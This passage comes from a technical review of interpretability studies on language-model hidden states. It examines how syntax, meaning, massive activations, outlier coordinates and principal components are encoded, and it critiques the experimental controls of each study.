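- *Meaningful-word latents* distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words.
- *Principal-component latents* line up with the first principal component of the hidden states.

The evidence is stronger for some of the six than for others. For the nullspace latents, Sun and colleagues intervened on the hidden states of the running model. Setting one latent's direction to a fixed value lowered the entropy of the predictions, and the effect was considerably smaller when they held the normalization factor constant. This agrees with what Stolfo and colleagues found for individual neurons.

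For the context-binding latents, Sun and colleagues pushed the model along one direction of a pair while it continued a text, and a second language model judged which topic the continuation resembled. For several pairs, the topic usually changed as expected. The judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the direction marks whatever topic is current, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out a single general meaning that is hard to put into words.

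The meaningful-word latents are the most directly related to parts of speech. Membership in the combined class of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted the activity of many dense latents in the early layers fairly well, with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Narrower classes, such as verbs alone, predicted it less well. The persistent signal is thus coarser than a part of speech, and it roughly matches the difference between rarer and more common words.

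A latent that is active on many tokens also does not necessarily account for much of the variance. One pair of dense latents in each layer captured most of the first principal component, but Sun and colleagues could not say what it encodes. The other dense latents lay mostly outside the top five components. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents were of the nullspace type and 20% were alphabet latents. Across the whole network, however, the six types account for fewer than half of all dense latents.

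## Sentence-level syntax: shared directions and the neurons grammar depends on

"We must carefully observe the rules" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers" have unrelated meanings but the same sequence of parts of speech. If a model's hidden states encode that sequence along a shared direction, the two sentences' hidden states will be more similar than their meanings justify, and removing the direction should make the meanings easier to compare. Some researchers have looked for such directions in finished sentence vectors, and others have damaged parts of running models to find out which parts grammar depends on.

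### Averaging out the meaning

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, isolated syntax in GPT-2 by averaging. They treated the activations Ψ for a sentence w as a sum of two parts:

Ψ(w) = ψ + z

The first part, ψ, is the same for all sentences with a given structure, and z depends on everything else, mainly the words. If z averages to zero over such sentences, the mean of their vectors approaches ψ as the number of sentences grows. As a check, the researchers trained linear models on these averages, which could predict a word's part of speech and its depth in the syntactic tree, but not its frequency or the semantic category of content words. When the team used the averages to predict brain scans of 345 people listening to stories, syntax and meaning appeared to share widely distributed brain areas.

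Santiago Acevedo, Alessandro Laio and Marco Baroni applied the same idea to DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They used 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words that followed 96 part-of-speech templates. They matched each sentence with an unrelated sentence in the same template, an English paraphrase with a different structure, and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Language models wrote the sentences, and the researchers checked samples.

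A sentence's *syntax centroid* is the average vector of the other sentences that share its template. Its *semantic centroid* is the average vector of its six translations. The syntax centroids still contain some meaning, because averaging k unrelated sentences leaves 1/k of the squared length of the sentence-specific part. That is about 5% for a typical template, which has 22 sentences, and 20% for the smallest, which have five.

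The team used two kinds of readout removal on sentence vectors. They projected out the direction of a vector's syntax centroid to remove structure, and the direction of its semantic centroid to remove meaning.

### Structure and meaning across the layers

Acevedo and colleagues built each sentence vector either by joining the hidden states of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves word order, or by averaging them, which does not.

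To compare the original sentences with their twins, they checked whether the two sets have the same neighbourhoods. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and looked up how the corresponding sentence ranks by distance in the other set. With N sentences and an average rank of r over both directions, the similarity is

similarity = 1 − 2r/N

For 2,000 sentences, unrelated sets have an average rank of about 1,000 and a similarity of 0. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300.

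With joined tokens, the similarity between originals and twins was above 0.7 at every layer. With averaged tokens, it was lower but stayed above 0.4. The similarity between originals and paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again at the last layer. Averaging the tokens raised this similarity, probably because paraphrases often change the word order. Qwen2-7B and Gemma-3-12B showed a similar pattern, although the similarity between paraphrases peaked earlier in Gemma and then dipped.

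### Removing structure and removing meaning

Removing the syntax centroids greatly reduced the similarity between twins, and removing the semantic centroids greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Removing the semantic centroids had little effect on the similarity between twins, no more than removing the semantic centroid of a random other sentence. Removing the syntax centroids also reduced the similarity between paraphrases, though less than removing the semantic centroids did.

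A sentence's grammatical structure includes information that affects its meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb, but Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the structure remains when the meaning is gone.

Two further tests complicate this account. The first measured how accurately a linear classifier trained on the intact twins identified each original sentence's template. The second measured how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest paraphrases by cosine similarity. The table shows the best result across all layers, with template accuracy first and paraphrase retrieval second.

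| Removed from the sentence vector | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% / 85% | 82% / 91% | 86% / 55% |
| Its semantic centroid | 85% / 66% | 82% / 66% | 86% / 42% |
| Its syntax centroid | 10% / 90% | 1% / 92% | 1% / 64% |
| A random semantic centroid | 85% / 83% | 82% / 88% | 85% / 53% |
| A random syntax centroid | 81% / 85% | 79% / 90% | 78% / 54% |

Removing structure made paraphrases easier to find in all three models, by 1 to 9 percentage points, while removing the structure of a random template did not. This is a mild form of masking. Sentences with the same template look alike, so removing what they share moves the paraphrase, which has a different structure, up the ranking. The gains come from single runs, so the 1-point gain in Qwen is weak evidence.

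The neighbourhood measure may have given the opposite result because of how ChatGPT paraphrased the sentences. It turned "We must carefully observe the rules" into "The rules must be followed with care", and it may well have rewritten other originals with the same template in a similar way. If so, originals and paraphrases would have similar neighbourhoods partly because of their structure, and removing structure would lower the score without removing any meaning. The researchers did not check for this, so the asymmetry is less certain than the finding that each centroid captures much of what it should.

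The drop in template accuracy also overstates the loss of information. The procedure removes the average vector of the sentence's own template, which a classifier trained on intact vectors would rely on. A classifier trained after the removal might recover much of the accuracy, as the noun-verb probe of Houghton and colleagues did.

### Is the syntax centroid a dominant direction?

An average over sentences with the same structure also contains whatever all sentences have in common. This shared part can matter for a projection, but it did not matter for Caucheteux and colleagues because they standardized the vectors before relating them to brain activity.

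Suppose a sentence vector is g + s + m, where g is the average of all sentences, s is what its template adds, and m is the rest. Let the three parts be at right angles, with lengths 3, 1 and 1. The syntax centroid is then g + s, and projecting it out leaves only m. Projecting out the centroid of a different template, g + s′, leaves

0.1g + s − 0.9s′ + m

The sentence keeps all of its own structure but loses nearly all of the common part and gains a strong trace of the wrong structure. If each sentence gains a different trace, sentences with the same template move apart.

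This could explain why mismatched syntax centroids also considerably reduced the similarity between twins, a question Acevedo and colleagues leave open. The effect was especially strong for joined tokens in the middle layers. The explanation is inferred from this arithmetic, and the paper neither proposes nor tests it. It assumes that the team did not subtract the overall average before these projections. They describe subtracting it for the classification and retrieval tests, where random centroids made little difference, as expected if the explanation is right.

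They also subtracted the overall average before measuring how much of a sentence vector's squared length lies along its centroids. In the central layers, the two centroids together accounted for at most about 40%. The structure centroid had the larger share in the early layers, and the meaning centroid had the larger share in the central ones. By comparison, a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically account for a few hundredths of a percent.

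But each syntax centroid is specific to one template. If each centroid accounted for 20% of the squared length of its template's sentences, and the 96 centroids were orthogonal, each centroid's direction would account for only about 0.2% of the total across all sentences. Real templates overlap, so a few directions shared by many of them could account for much more. Comparing the centroids with the top principal components would show whether they do.

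The measurements also provide little information about outlier dimensions and massive activations, because the team first capped extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The evidence therefore supports a strong structural component in each sentence vector, but it does not show that the dominant directions of the whole space encode syntax.

### Separate directions, shared coordinates

After centering, the syntactic and semantic centroids of a sentence had an average cosine of about 0.1, which suggests that structure and meaning lie along largely separate directions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how well the two can be separated in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They trained a matrix to transform sentence vectors so that each could be split into a syntax block, a semantics block and a remainder. One version of the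 matrix could only reorder the coordinates, another could rotate the space, and a third could be any invertible matrix that did not stretch the space too unevenly.

The training data consisted of 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence of the same structure. The researchers then tested both blocks on new sentences. In the syntax task, the one sentence with the right structure was mixed with 70 paraphrases. In the semantics task, the one paraphrase was mixed with 70 sentences of the same structure. The selectivity score for a task is

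(a − b) / a

where a is the accuracy of the block meant for that task and b is the accuracy of the other block. It is 1 if the other block is useless and 0 if both do equally well.

| Allowed transformation | Syntax selectivity | Semantics selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.94 | 0.66 |

These figures are for one model, which the paper identifies as GPT-2 XL in the text and as Pythia-410M in the caption. They suggest that the same coordinates carry both structure and meaning, so splitting the coordinates into two groups, by size or any other criterion, will not separate structure from meaning well. This agrees with the part-of-speech probes, where a random tenth of the directions did almost as well as the most amplified tenth.

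The syntax block could partly reflect shared function words, because sentences with the same structure in the published examples also share words such as "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues removed subspaces from small recurrent networks while the networks were running, but they tested the language models only by comparing finished vectors. The results show that the two kinds of information are separable, but not that the models process them separately.

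### Why a model might keep the structure available

One explanation for the persistence of structure is that next-word prediction rewards it. The probability of the next word splits into two factors:

P(word | context) = P(class | context) × P(word | class, context)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so it is the sum of one term for the class and one for the word within the class. After "We must carefully", the sentence structure makes a verb likely whatever the topic, and the topic helps decide between "observe" and "stir". The class term is part of the loss at every position, so a model benefits from having the sentence structure available in the last layer, where it computes its prediction. Topic is less useful where the next word is likely to be "the" or "of".

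Three findings fit this explanation. The similarity between twins remains high up to the last layer, while that between paraphrases falls there. In Pythia-6.9B, Acevedo and colleagues found that the syntax centroids captured up to about half of the squared length very early in training, before the semantic centroids' share had built up. A model would develop in this order if learning structure reduced the loss faster than learning meaning. Houghton and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix amplifies the difference between nouns and verbs.

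But these findings don't test why the similarity persists, and there is a simpler explanation. A word's embedding already contains much information about its part of speech. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so this information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Similarity could therefore stay high at every layer even if training did not specifically reward it.

A direct test would be to remove the structural component while the model generates text and check whether the model starts choosing words of the wrong class. Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene during generation. Experiments on individual neurons come closer, although nobody has linked those neurons to the syntax centroids.

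### Clamping the negative inputs of a few neurons

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied feed-forward neurons whose weighted input to the nonlinear function has an unusual distribution. They recorded each neuron's input values on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed their Wasserstein distance from a bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to match the curve. Neurons with large distances are called *Wasserstein neurons*. Because the rescaling removes differences in size, this criterion does not select for magnitude.

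Wasserstein neurons often produce very different sums for similar inputs. One in Pythia-1.4B separates certain occurrences of "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most, both sums were negative. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so the difference can still affect later layers, even though researchers often treat neurons with negative sums as inactive.

The team tested whether models use this difference by setting the negative sums to zero while the model ran and leaving positive ones alone. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in every layer doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while doubling it in Qwen3-8B took 5%. The same edit to random neurons did far less damage.

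Almost any serious damage to a model lowers its scores on grammar tests, so the key comparison is with a model damaged equally in another way. For this control, Kong and colleagues clamped the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances until perplexity rose as much as it did from clamping 1% of the Wasserstein neurons. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen, 35% to 40% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

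The team then tested both versions on BLiMP and TSE, which consist of pairs of slightly different sentences, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell sharply in all three models when the team clamped the Wasserstein neurons, but not in the control.

In Llama, the Wasserstein edit raised the loss more than the control did on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, but not on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Early layers mattered most. Clamping only the first four increased errors by 20% on negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. In Pythia-1.4B, the same edit harmed grammar more at later training checkpoints, as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve. The controls showed little or no such trend.

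This is good evidence that grammar depends heavily on a small group of neurons, but the control spreads the damage over 20 to 50 times as many neurons. Clamping another small set of neurons that does equal damage would show whether grammar is sensitive to Wasserstein neurons in particular or to any concentrated damage.

Massive activations probably do not explain the result. A neuron that writes a spike on the first token could also have an unusual distribution, because one of its values is extreme. But in the SwiGLU blocks that Mao and colleagues studied, a large positive input to SiLU triggers the spike, and this edit leaves positive inputs unchanged.

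### Zeroing whole tokens in BERT

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, removed entire token vectors instead of neurons. For each token in a text, they computed its cosine similarity to every token and fitted a straight line predicting the tokens' vector lengths from these similarities. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if those vectors tend to be long. A magnet's strength is the R² of the fit. They therefore chose tokens by how each one relates to the lengths of other vectors, not by the length of its own vector.

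In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, function words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets. The correlation between magnet strength and word type reached 0.8.

The researchers then zeroed every repelling magnet with an R² above 0.5 in versions of BERT fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging and for classifying sentiment. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random tokens.

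| Layer | Tagging: random tokens zeroed | Tagging: magnets zeroed | Sentiment: random tokens zeroed | Sentiment: magnets zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 6.8% | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 11.3% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 42.7% | 89.6% | 81.8% |

The paper reports that the intact models were 91.5% accurate at tagging and 94.9% accurate at sentiment. These numbers are probably swapped, because tagging accuracy was 94.9% even after the team zeroed tokens in layers 10 and 11.

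The drop in tagging is large, but its cause is unclear. Function words help identify the words around them ("the" usually comes before a noun), so removing them should hurt tagging regardless of how they are chosen. BERT's special markers are also tokens, and many attention heads use them as sinks. If they are among the magnets, zeroing them could disrupt attention throughout the model, and a random selection would include them less often. Zeroing random function words while leaving the special markers intact would be a better control.

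The claim that early magnets matter for syntax but much less for meaning also depends on the layer. The contrast is much clearer at layer 2 than at layer 1, where sentiment accuracy fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Changing a vector's length or its angle

Removing a dominant direction usually makes a hidden state much shorter and can also change its direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared the effects of length and direction in Pythia-410M. They rescaled the hidden states of all tokens in layers 8 to 15 or rotated them in a random direction, without selecting any units.

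To make the comparison fair, both edits moved the vector h by the same distance δ. Rescaling multiplied h by 1 ± δ/‖h‖, and rotation turned it by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²))

For a typical vector of length 20 and δ = 5, this means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning it by about 14 degrees. The table shows the effects on next-token loss and on accuracy in choosing between verb forms such as "run" and "runs". The intact model had a loss of 4.11 and an accuracy of 89.5%.

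| Distance δ | Loss increase: length | Loss increase: angle | Agreement accuracy: length | Agreement accuracy: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation increased the loss far more than changes in length did, but changes in length did more harm to agreement. At δ = 5, rotation lowered the typical probability of the correct next token from 1.6% to 0.04%, yet the model still chose the right verb form almost as often as before. This can happen because the agreement test only compares two similar sentences, so an error that affects both equally does not change the result.

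It is less clear why length matters for agreement. LayerNorm cancels a change in length at the input of the next block, but the change remains in the residual stream, where it alters the relative weight of later additions. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes depth in the syntactic tree. The correlation between length and depth was only 0.14, or about 2% of the variance. Random rescaling reduced it to 0.04, but would weaken any correlation with length.

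If length matters in this way, some of the grammatical damage from removing a large direction in a running model could come from the change in length rather than from lost information. The evidence is narrow, since the agreement test had 200 sentence pairs and covered one grammatical rule. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm, the pattern for loss reversed, and small changes in length did about five times as much harm as rotations.

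### Neurons that disable every ability

Removing a few neurons can also damage a model so badly that it has no grammar left to test. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) added strong random noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed neurons from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing seven raised perplexity from 5.4 to about 3.9 million.

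Three of the largest models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks the team tried, including multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score above zero. The models could presumably no longer produce usable answers of any kind, so these scores are not evidence of a specific effect on grammar.

Qin and colleagues chose the neurons for their sensitivity to noise, not their magnitude. In the 70-billion-parameter models they compared, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons with the largest activations did much less damage than zeroing the noise-sensitive ones. However, they ranked neurons by the absolute change in activation, without dividing by each neuron's usual activation size, so the ranking favours neurons that can take large values.

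Some of these neurons may be the source of massive activations. Most of them are in the output matrices of feed-forward blocks in the outer layers, where a "neuron" appears to mean one coordinate of what the block adds to the residual stream. Zeroing a handful of massive activations in LLaMA2-7B also destroyed the model. A link to massive activations could explain why zeroing the neurons one after another had little effect until nearly all of them were zeroed. As long as one very large coordinate remains, RMSNorm still shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The weak effect of zeroing the largest activations counts against this explanation. Fixing the neurons at their average values instead of zero would help to test it, since doing the same to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B caused almost no harm.

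## Dominant dimensions that carry task, topic and format

Most of the dominant coordinates described so far encode a constant, a preference for common words or some grammatical information. Some also vary with things a user cares about, such as whether a film review is positive or a text is about biology. Removing such a coordinate from finished vectors could discard useful information along with the distortion.

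### Classifying sentences with one coordinate

An early case for useful outliers came from Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight small models on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognizing duplicate questions. They called a coordinate an outlier if its variance across sentence vectors was at least five times the average. From each fine-tuned model they took the coordinate ρ with the highest variance and used it alone as a classifier:

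label = 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε, otherwise 0

Here μ_ρ is the coordinate's mean over 500 training sentences, and ε is the shift between −50 and 50 that gives the best training accuracy. They reversed the inequality if that worked better. They also tried the rule on every other coordinate. The table shows the average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Model | Whole fine-tuned model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best single coordinate |
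|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 67.6% |

On film reviews, one coordinate of GPT-2 gave 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole model. The highest-variance coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa did much worse, but each model had another coordinate that was nearly as accurate as the full model. The scores in the last column are biased slightly upward because each is the highest among several hundred coordinates.

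The better coordinates also tended to have more variance. This makes sense because fine-tuning pushes the vectors of the two classes apart. Suppose a coordinate averages a for one class and −a for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the classes are equally common, its variance is a² + 1. At a = 3 the variance is 10, and a threshold at 0 sorts 99.9% of the sentences correctly. A coordinate that comes to separate the classes can therefore become an outlier. This would explain why BERT had 2 outliers before fine-tuning and 62 afterwards, counted over all tasks and training runs.

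In GPT-2, by contrast, the three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have encoded the task in coordinates that already dominated. Rudman and colleagues applied their rule only to fine-tuned models, so their result doesn't show whether these coordinates carried sentiment beforehand. But deleting the largest coordinates from a fine-tuned GPT-2's vectors could remove most of what the fine-tuning achieved.

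### Large values in queries and keys

The next experiment concerns the query and key vectors that an attention head compares, rather than the hidden state. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, measured how large each coordinate d of each head h is over a text:

M_{h,d} = √(Σₛ Q²_{s,h,d})

The sum runs over the tokens s, and Q is the query. The same sum is computed for keys. A value counts as massive if it is more than five times the average over that head's coordinates.

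The large values in queries and keys differ from massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces massive activations to a single layer, whereas the large query and key values are present from the first layer onward. They also sit at similar coordinates in many heads. GPT-2 has massive activations in its hidden states but lacks this pattern in its queries and keys.

Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most recent models use to encode word order and GPT-2 does not. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates pair j of the token at position m by the angle m·θⱼ, where

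θⱼ = 10,000^(−2j/d)

and d is here the number of coordinates per head. If d = 128, the first pair turns by one radian per token, while the last needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. The slow pairs hardly register position in a text of ordinary length, which leaves them free to carry content. The large values cluster in these slow pairs. They appeared in all the RoPE models that the team examined and in none of the models without RoPE. They look much the same before and after the rotation, so the weights must have learned to produce them during training.

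To find out what the values do, the team replaced them while the model processed the prompt but not while it wrote the answer. Some tasks, such as solving a word problem or finding a passkey in meaningless text, required information from the prompt. Others required only facts learned in training. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
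|---|---|---|---|
| *Information in the prompt* | | | |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3% → 15.1% | 76.9% → 4.0% | 86.6% → 16.1% |
| Algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) | 63.8% → 16.5% | 53.5% → 9.7% | 56.7% → 19.7% |
| Passkey of length 12 in up to 256 tokens | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7% → 1.8% | 95.4% → 11.0% | 96.8% → 6.5% |
| *Stored facts* | | | |
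| Cities and their countries | 99.7% → 76.4% | 99.4% → 88.2% | 97.7% → 81.5% |
| Sports | 91.0% → 73.5% | 95.0% → 74.5% | 95.0% → 74.0% |
| Art | 84.0% → 68.0% | 93.5% → 64.0% | 96.0% → 69.5% |
| Celebrities | 92.5% → 82.0% | 95.0% → 73.0% | 93.5% → 71.0% |

As a control, the team replaced the smallest values instead. No score then changed by more than 2.7 points.

The large contrast between the two groups of tasks overstates how selective the damage is. Guessing the sentiment of a review would be right half the time, so scores of 2% to 11% mean the models mostly failed to give a usable answer. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity on these reviews rose to about 80 and the output became highly repetitive. Recall also suffered. The city questions have yes-or-no answers, so Gemma's drop to 76.4% took it nearly halfway to chance. The control is also weak, because replacing a value near zero with an average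 near zero hardly changes the vector. A better control would change other coordinates enough to disturb the attention scores by the same amount.

Prompts that contradict stored facts provide better evidence. The team told the models that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact Llama and Qwen models gave the original answer about half the time, and did so significantly more often when the large values were disrupted. General damage rarely raises a score, so the increase supports the claim that the models had lost some access to the prompt.

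These results do not necessarily conflict with the mean-replacement test of Sun, Chen and colleagues, which did almost no harm, because that test gave each entry its own usual value. Jin and colleagues used the average over the entire query or key tensor, which removes both the variation and the usual value. Setting the values to zero had a similar effect (1.6% on GSM8K in Llama, compared with 4.0% with the average). The experiment therefore does not show whether the models need the variation in these values or only their typical level.

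If a slow pair had the same large values in every key, it would add nearly the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax would cancel it. For the values to matter this much, at least some keys must differ. They could differ because the words have different meanings, or because the first token differs from all the others and serves as an attention sink. The replacement would remove both differences. Disrupting every key except the first token's would help to distinguish these two explanations.

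### Coordinates tied to school subjects

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that the largest coordinates of the hidden state specialize in particular subjects. They took 100 questions per subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from algebra to world religions. They used half of the questions to find the important coordinates and the other half to test them.

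The first step was to set each coordinate to zero in every layer and see which ones affected accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the most harmful coordinate to remove for each subject lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points, from 56.5%. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy by 51.3 points, from 73.3%. Zeroing most other coordinates made almost no difference.

Testing thousands of coordinates this way is slow, so the team proposed a shortcut based on size. The score of coordinate j is

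sⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/N) Σₙ | (1/T) Σₜ hⱼ |

where hⱼ is the coordinate's value on token t of question n in layer l. The formula averages over the tokens of a question, takes the absolute value, and then averages over questions and layers. For each subject, the 100 coordinates with the highest scores included 89% of the ten most damaging ones. A random choice of 100 from Gemma's 2,304 coordinates would include about 4%. Size is therefore a good guide to which coordinates the model cannot do without.

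The ranking of coordinates is a much poorer guide to subject. In the published examples, biology and mathematics share the four highest-ranked coordinates and eight of the top ten. Coordinate 1068 has its highest values on words such as "the", "is" and "to". Coordinate 1645 responds to the test format, with high values on "Answer", "questions" and "must".

Other coordinates follow subject matter. In biology questions, 73 of the 100 tokens with the highest values on coordinate 2106 were biological terms, such as "ATP", "phosphorylation" and "fatty". In mathematics questions, most of the tokens with the highest values on this coordinate were general words.

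Coordinate 1046 distinguishes digits and symbols in mathematics from other text, but saying it "activates" on them is misleading because its large magnitudes occur on the other words. In one geometry question, its ten highest values ran from 0.4 down to −6.3, so it was near zero on digits and more negative on everything else.

Coordinate 334 ranks first in all four subjects that Roh and colleagues examined in detail, and they describe it as a marker of topic words and a classifier of subjects. It reaches about 2,044 on the start marker, which is a massive activation, and stays above 100 on many other tokens. In a question about lipids, its value was 148 on "lipids", 147 on "biology", 121 on "the" and 116 on the question mark. It rises on topic words, but only slightly compared with its usual level. Its value on "mathematics" in another question was also 147, so a later layer cannot use it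 to distinguish a text about biology from one about mathematics.

A control provides some evidence that the ranking is specific to subjects. Zeroing the fifth-ranked coordinate for the subject being tested lowered Gemma's accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 1.9 points when the coordinate was the fifth-ranked one for a random other subject. The difference is about 40 of 2,850 questions.

The team then used the coordinates to improve the model's answers. For each subject, they averaged the hidden states of questions that the model had answered correctly and subtracted the average for questions it had got wrong. Adding a multiple of the difference v to the hidden state during a run is called activation steering. Their version adds only the entries of v at the k highest-scoring coordinates:

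h′ = h + α (m ⊙ v)

The mask m is 1 at those coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and α sets the steering strength. Restricting steering to those coordinates raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary steering. The restricted version did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and the same in 18. Its average gain was also larger in four other models.

These gains are probably too high. The team reported the best result for each subject over all settings, measured on 50 questions, so each question was worth 2 points. Picking the best of many settings produces some apparent gain even if steering does nothing, and the restricted version had one more setting to tune, k. When k was the same for all subjects, the restricted version's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.1 points, so most of the advantage disappeared. The comparison also needs a control that steers the same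 number of random coordinates, to show whether the large ones are special or steering fewer coordinates is less disruptive.

### A component that sets the form of an answer

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) found a principal component that mostly affects how a model phrases its answer. They compared the hidden states of neighbouring layers in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and found an abrupt change around layer 12. At that layer, they computed the principal components of the last-token hidden states from many prompts. They then removed the top components from a prompt's last-token hidden state and let the model continue.

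The components were computed after centering, so the edit removes only a prompt's deviation from the average along each component. This is closer to replacing the prompt's value with the mean than to setting it to zero.

Without the top component, the model tended to answer questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, more directly. When asked what people use to sense visual things, the intact model began with "The correct answer is (D) cornea", and the edited model began with "D: cornea". The team counted 87% of responses as keeping their content. Stock phrasing, such as an opening "Sure!", changed in 62% of responses, another 21% had different wording, and 17% were identical to the originals.

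In the same example, removing the top three components instead led the model to go on to explain why nerves, the tibia and the nostril were wrong. Removing ten components had little further effect. Liu and colleagues conclude from a few example responses that the second and third components help to condense reasoning into a conclusion, but these components could equally control answer length.

The finding about format is stronger, since the same edit at layers 6 and 20 left the answers unchanged. This makes it less likely that the edit at layer 12 worked by disturbing the model in general, although removing a random direction at that layer would be a more direct check. The position also helps explain the result. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to produce the first word of its reply, so differences between prompts there may well concern how the reply should open. Removing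 this component would help when comparing prompts by meaning, because it can make two unrelated questions look alike, but anyone trying to control the style of the answers would want to keep it.

### How much the signs carry

If large values matter mainly for their size, flattening them should preserve much of the information. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) tested an extreme case by replacing every positive entry in the final hidden state with 1 and every negative entry with −1, then computing the logits with the unembedding matrix as usual. The table shows how often the intact model's top prediction remained among the five highest-scoring words across 200 prompts.

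| Model | All signs | Signs of the 800 largest entries | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 84.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 72.0% | 81.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.5% | 77.0% | 0% |

The test measures agreement with the model's own prediction, not with the actual next word. The top prediction stayed first less often, in 38% to 63% of cases.

Nalagatla interprets signs as the content of a hidden state and magnitudes as the model's confidence. Part of the result follows from geometry, however. The cosine between a vector and its own signs is

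cos(h, sign(h)) = Σ |hᵢ| / (√d ‖h‖)

When a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine between the vector and its signs is about 0.80 in any high-dimensional space, so the signs preserve most of the vector's direction whatever the coordinates stand for. Keeping only the signs of the 800 largest of 2,560 entries by magnitude raises the cosine to 0.86, because tiny entries no longer count as much as large ones. This matches the improvement in the table and means that magnitudes also carry content, since they determine which signs to keep.

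An outlier lowers the cosine between a vector and its signs. For the vector from the opening section, with 999 entries of size 1 and one of size 100, it is only 0.33. If a model's predictions survive such a change of direction, they do not depend on the outlier's full size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that exact magnitudes matter little than it is about what individual coordinates mean. Taking signs after a random rotation would test whether the individual coordinates are meaningful, since a rotation mixes them but preserves the geometry.

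Nalagatla also used signs to recognize categories of words, such as animals or professions. Nalagatla ran each vocabulary entry through the model on its own, then used 50 examples of a category to find the coordinates that usually have the same sign for that category. Any other word's score is the share of those coordinates on which its sign matches. The separation between category members and the rest of the vocabulary averaged 0.97 to 0.99 across 175 categories, on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

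These inputs have only one token, so every word occupied the first position. In a model such as Mistral 7B, the massive activation at that position makes the cosine between almost any two words close to 1. Counting signs treats that activation as one dimension among hundreds, however large it is. The high scores suggest that the vector already contained the category and that the massive activation would have masked it in a cosine comparison.

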